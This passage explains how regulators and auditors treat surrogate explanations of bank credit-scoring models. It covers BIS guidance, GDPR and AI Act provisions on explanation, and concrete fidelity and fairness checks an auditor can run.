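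Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues are more willing to accept approximate explanations in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The views are their own and do not bind banks or supervisors. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* summarizes the limitations they describe, including explanations that do not faithfully represent the model's decision or that change drastically after small changes to the input. They nevertheless suggest that regulators might allow a hard-to-explain model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest safeguards such as limiting where banks may use them.

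In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. Other articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which, as Bordt and colleagues point out, lacks the binding force of the articles. Although the law is not settled, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest should include access to one's data and to what-if queries, and that surrogates alone do not satisfy it.

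Bordt and colleagues discussed a draft of the EU's AI Act that contained no general duty to explain decisions. Article 86 of the final Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring do not yet apply in late 2026. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a minimum fidelity for a surrogate, so an auditor has to choose and defend a threshold.

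### Checks an auditor can run

The auditor first needs the complete surrogates, including their intercepts, as well as the sampling scheme and kernel width. The easiest check is to compare f(x0) with g(x0) for a sample of applicants, recording the size of each difference and whether the classes match. Passing this check is not enough to show local fidelity, because adding a constant to g can always make the two values equal at x0.

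The auditor next tests the surrogate on fresh, realistic perturbations, scoring it separately at several distances from x0 and, if the decision boundary runs through the neighborhood, on each side of the boundary. Reporting RMSE next to R² helps distinguish a poor surrogate from a region where f is nearly flat.

Both checks should report results for each group, with margins of error. A random sample of 1,000 applicants will include about 100 people from a group that makes up a tenth of the total. If the surrogate agrees with f for 65 of those 100, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. Sampling 400 people from each group instead reduces the margin to about five. The auditor should score the explanations in the form that applicants receive them, after any shortening.

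The auditor can then query f directly to test what the explanation implies. For the refused applicant, g predicts that reducing debt to a typical level would lower the risk to 0.54, while f gives 0.50. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in one protected attribute, and then pairs that differ in two. If f does not take these attributes as inputs, the pairs will always get the same result. In that case, the auditor has to compare f's decisions and error rates across real groups, because f may still use features that stand in for the attributes.

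Running the neighborhood check on 800 applicants with 200 fresh perturbations each takes 160,000 queries, which most models of tabular data can process quickly. An applicant who gets only five queries cannot run it. They would do better to check the bank's record of their data first, which takes no queries, and then use all five to test changes they could make or features they suspect the bank should not have used.
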